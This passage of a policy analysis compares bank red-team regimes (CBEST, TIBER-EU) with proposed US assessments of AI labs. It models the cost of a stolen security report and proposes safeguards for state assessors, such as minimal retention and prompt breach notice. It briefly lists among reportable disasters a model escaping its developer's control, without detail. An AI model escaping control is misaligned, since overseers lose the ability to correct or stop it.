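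### How CBEST tests a bank

CBEST is a scheme that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, have used since 2014 to test banks and other important financial firms. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* sets out the process, which works as follows for a bank:

1. The regulator writes to the bank to request a test and identifies the services whose failure would do the most harm. The bank has 40 working days to contact its supervisors.
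2. The bank appoints a small control group of senior staff. Nobody else at the bank knows about the test, so its defenders should react as they would to a real attack. The group gives the project a code name unrelated to the bank's own.
3. The control group hires two kinds of accredited company, one to gather threat intelligence and one to carry out the attack. The companies must employ people who have passed exams set by CREST, an industry body for security testers.
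4. For about ten weeks, the intelligence company studies the bank as an attacker would. It writes scenarios based on real hacking groups and considers attacks by a dishonest employee or through a supplier.
5. For about 14 weeks, the testers plan and carry out attacks on the bank's live systems and write up what they find. They try to capture agreed targets, called "flags". If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg up" to the next stage.
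6. The testers report how far they got and what they think they could have done with more time.
7. The bank writes a repair plan. The regulator comments on it and then follows the repairs, often for six to twelve months.

The test usually takes nine to twelve months, and banks don't pass or fail it. The leg up and the testers' opinion in step 6 make the result more informative when the testers run out of time. If the testers took six weeks to get through the outer defences but only an hour to reach the payment system once inside, the regulator learns that the bank depends too much on its outer defences.

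CBEST also requires each side to report cheating by the other. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of hiding a weak system or warning its security staff about the test. The bank must tell the regulator if it thinks a testing company is using unqualified people.

### Who holds the findings

The bank and its contractors hold the full technical reports. Before the regulator gets its copy, the bank removes staff names, internet addresses, server names and the commands the testers used. The regulator might learn that an attacker could reach the payment system through a badly protected administrator account, but not which account. A thief who stole this version would still know what kind of weakness to look for, but would have to do more work to find it.

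The protection is incomplete because the regulator can ask for all the drafts and supporting information. The testers also have the details and could misuse what they know, as HackerOne's dishonest employee did. Under the guide, banks should set minimum security and confidentiality requirements in the testers' contracts, which gives a careful bank some control over this risk.

The regulators publish a yearly summary of the weaknesses they have seen, without naming any bank. The aim is for the whole industry to learn from the tests, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* counted 469 successful attack techniques across 13 tests, or about 36 per test. He also complained that such tests describe a bank's defences at only one moment.

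The published results are good evidence that CBEST finds weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that it prevents break-ins, because they don't compare tested banks with similar untested ones. Customers also cannot learn how their own bank did. An AI lab's customers and government may want to know more than bank customers can, so a regulator of labs could publish the security level each lab had reached without publishing its weaknesses.

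### TIBER-EU

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar scheme in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU*. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) likewise describes using threat intelligence to run red-team tests on live systems.

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required major banks to have such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The ECB (2025) notes that only the act and its technical standards are legally binding, while TIBER-EU is guidance on how to comply. Keeping the testing method in guidance lets regulators improve it without waiting for a new law. The same arrangement would suit AI labs, since new hacking tools such as Artex can make a testing method outdated within months.

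Neither scheme would work for AI labs without changes. Labs rebuild their systems too often for a test every three years, and even CBEST's nine to twelve months is slow. CBEST's tests may also leave out physical attacks, but a spy could steal a lab's secrets with a recorder hidden behind a television. State testers could concentrate on these gaps. Banks cooperate with financial regulators because the regulators have power over them, but a lab can still leave the security partnerships planned under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.

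### A red team finds ten weaknesses

Suppose an NSA red team tests a lab and finds ten weaknesses. It writes them up in a file on the agency's classified network, which is backed up. Sixty people can open the file, including the red team, its managers, some analysts, and the administrators and contractors who run the network. Nobody has set a date for deleting it.

Two weeks later, a spy copies the file. The agency takes 11 months to notice, about as long as OPM took to notice its second intruder. It then takes another five months to tell the lab, about as long as CISA took to write to the chemical plants. The lab has been repairing the weaknesses in the meantime, but it has no idea that anyone else knows about them. (The numbers of weaknesses and readers and the repair times are invented.)

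| Weakness | Number | Lab repairs it after | Time the thief can use each one before the lab hears of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with weak passwords | 4 | 1 week | None |
| Servers with outdated software | 3 | 1 month | Half a month |
| Faults in the design of the network | 2 | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| An office that is easy to bug from next door | 1 | 2 years | 16 months |

One rough measure of the danger is to add up the months for every weakness:

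(3 × 0.5) + (2 × 5.5) + (1 × 16) = 28.5 months

If the agency had noticed the theft within three days and called the lab the next day, the thief would have had six weaknesses for four days each, or 24 days in total. The lab could then have disconnected the servers, watched the faulty parts of the network and moved sensitive conversations out of the office.

Quick repairs help as well, since four of the ten weaknesses were useless to the thief from the start. But most of the danger comes from the three slowest repairs, which the lab can do little to speed up. The measure doesn't account for differences in severity. A single faulty server might give a thief direct access to the weights, and half a month would then be enough time to steal them.

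Suppose the red team writes its report on an isolated computer at the lab. Six people can open it, two of them from the agency. The agency takes away a single page with the number of weaknesses, their severity and the deadlines for repairing them. It also wipes the logs on the laptops and servers its team used for the attack, because the logs could reveal the same weaknesses. The team returns to check each repair, and the lab deletes the technical details once the repair has worked.

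A spy who breaks into the agency this time will learn from the file that the lab had ten weaknesses, but not where they were. The testers will still remember some of the weaknesses, which is a reason to keep the team small.

The lab could rewrite a report stored on its own computer. To detect this, the agency can keep a *hash* of the report, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one word of the report produces a different code, and a thief who steals the code cannot work out the report from it. When the testers return, they recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the one the agency kept.

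The agency would also lose some ability to compare labs and learn from their mistakes. It could keep general lessons without the labs' names, as the British regulators do, but with only about five labs, the source would often be easy to guess.

### Conditions on a state assessor

The example suggests four conditions that a lab, or a law, should impose on a state agency before it tests the lab's defences.

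1. *The detailed findings stay at the lab.* The agency keeps only what it needs to follow the repairs. If it must hold more for a time, both sides agree in advance on the date when it will delete every copy, including backups. Laws on government records may make deletion difficult, which is another reason not to let the agency have the details in the first place.

2. *Few people can read them.* Suppose each reader has a one in a thousand chance of misusing the file in a given year. With 60 readers, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 6 per cent, and with six readers it is about 0.6 per cent. The count has to include administrators and contractors, since Snowden was both.

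3. *Somebody outside the agency inspects how it protects the lab's information.* The CIA's own reviewers accredited the network that Schulte robbed. The Pentagon's auditors, who came from outside the NSA, did better there in 2016. The lab should get the result of such an inspection promptly.

4. *The agency tells the lab about any breach that may have exposed its information.* The deadline should be a few days from the agency's first suspicion, whether or not the agency has decided that the breach is a "major incident". The duty should also cover the agency's contractors.

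Agencies may resist the fourth condition because they sometimes want to watch an intruder in secret. That concern is fair, but the agency could warn one or two named people at the lab in person without alerting the intruder. A bigger limitation is that the duty to warn does little good unless inspectors have confirmed that the agency would notice a theft.

These conditions would make an assessment slower and less convenient for the agency, whose staff would have to travel to the lab to read their own report. That seems a minor burden for tests that happen once or twice a year at about five companies. A lab could insist on all four conditions before joining a partnership under Memorandum 11, without waiting for Congress.

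### The proposals of late 2026

American lawmakers and researchers have put forward several plans for assessing AI labs, most of which focus on what models can do.

| Proposal | Status | Who would assess | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the labs | Models, before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, late 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Models, before release |
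| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Labs and their models |
| Illinois law | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | Large AI developers |
| Federation of American Scientists | Recommendations, October 2026 | Federally funded research centres | Models' hacking abilities |

The SAFE AI Act would give the state the largest role. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The sponsors' announcement lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from the labs, but not the protection of model weights or any duty on the evaluators to protect what they learn (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline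 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

That second omission matters even if the evaluators never test a lab's defences. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the existing voluntary reviews may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-team tests. Evaluators who worked inside a lab every day would learn much more, so foreign intelligence services would want their notes.

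Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act would rely on independent organisations for testing, an arrangement close to CBEST. In their comparison of the bills, Hashim and colleagues do not describe a test of labs' own security or what would happen if one of these organisations lost a lab's files.

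Anthropic's draft comes closer on both points. Its evaluators would periodically examine the lab as well as its models, so they could look at how the lab guards its weights. The draft would also require evaluators to register and bar them from accepting payment that depended on the result. If they found an imminent risk of certain disasters, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Bot Mutiny lists these as disasters that stem from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Poor protection of the weights would not obviously count, although a thief could use stolen weights for a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

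The 72-hour rule is a useful precedent for a breach deadline, but it covers dangers the evaluators find at the lab, not a break-in at the evaluators' own offices. The draft has drawn strong criticism for other reasons, including Hashim's (2026) argument in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A lawmaker could reject the parts Hashim criticizes and still borrow the rules for evaluators.

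Illinois is the only one of the five with a law in force or on its way. The state will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit would be a natural time to check how a lab guards its weights. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the measure as a model safety bill, and an auditor who focused on models could easily leave out the lab's own defences. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have required third-party audits nationwide, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

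The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. They could provide a second opinion on the NSA's model tests. However, they might hesitate to embarrass the agencies that fund them. The proposal also includes no duty to tell developers about a breach.

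The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that it has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the order came from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An intelligence official is therefore pushing the labs towards private assessors, which is a sensible division of work. But labs that hire auditors in a hurry may not decide where the findings will go, and the auditors' files could be less secure than the agencies'.

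As their sponsors and commentators describe them, none of these proposals would impose all four conditions on an assessor. The conditions matter most for the SAFE AI Act, because it would bring government staff into the labs. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Representative Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said in November that the sponsors were still seeking experts' comments on the text.
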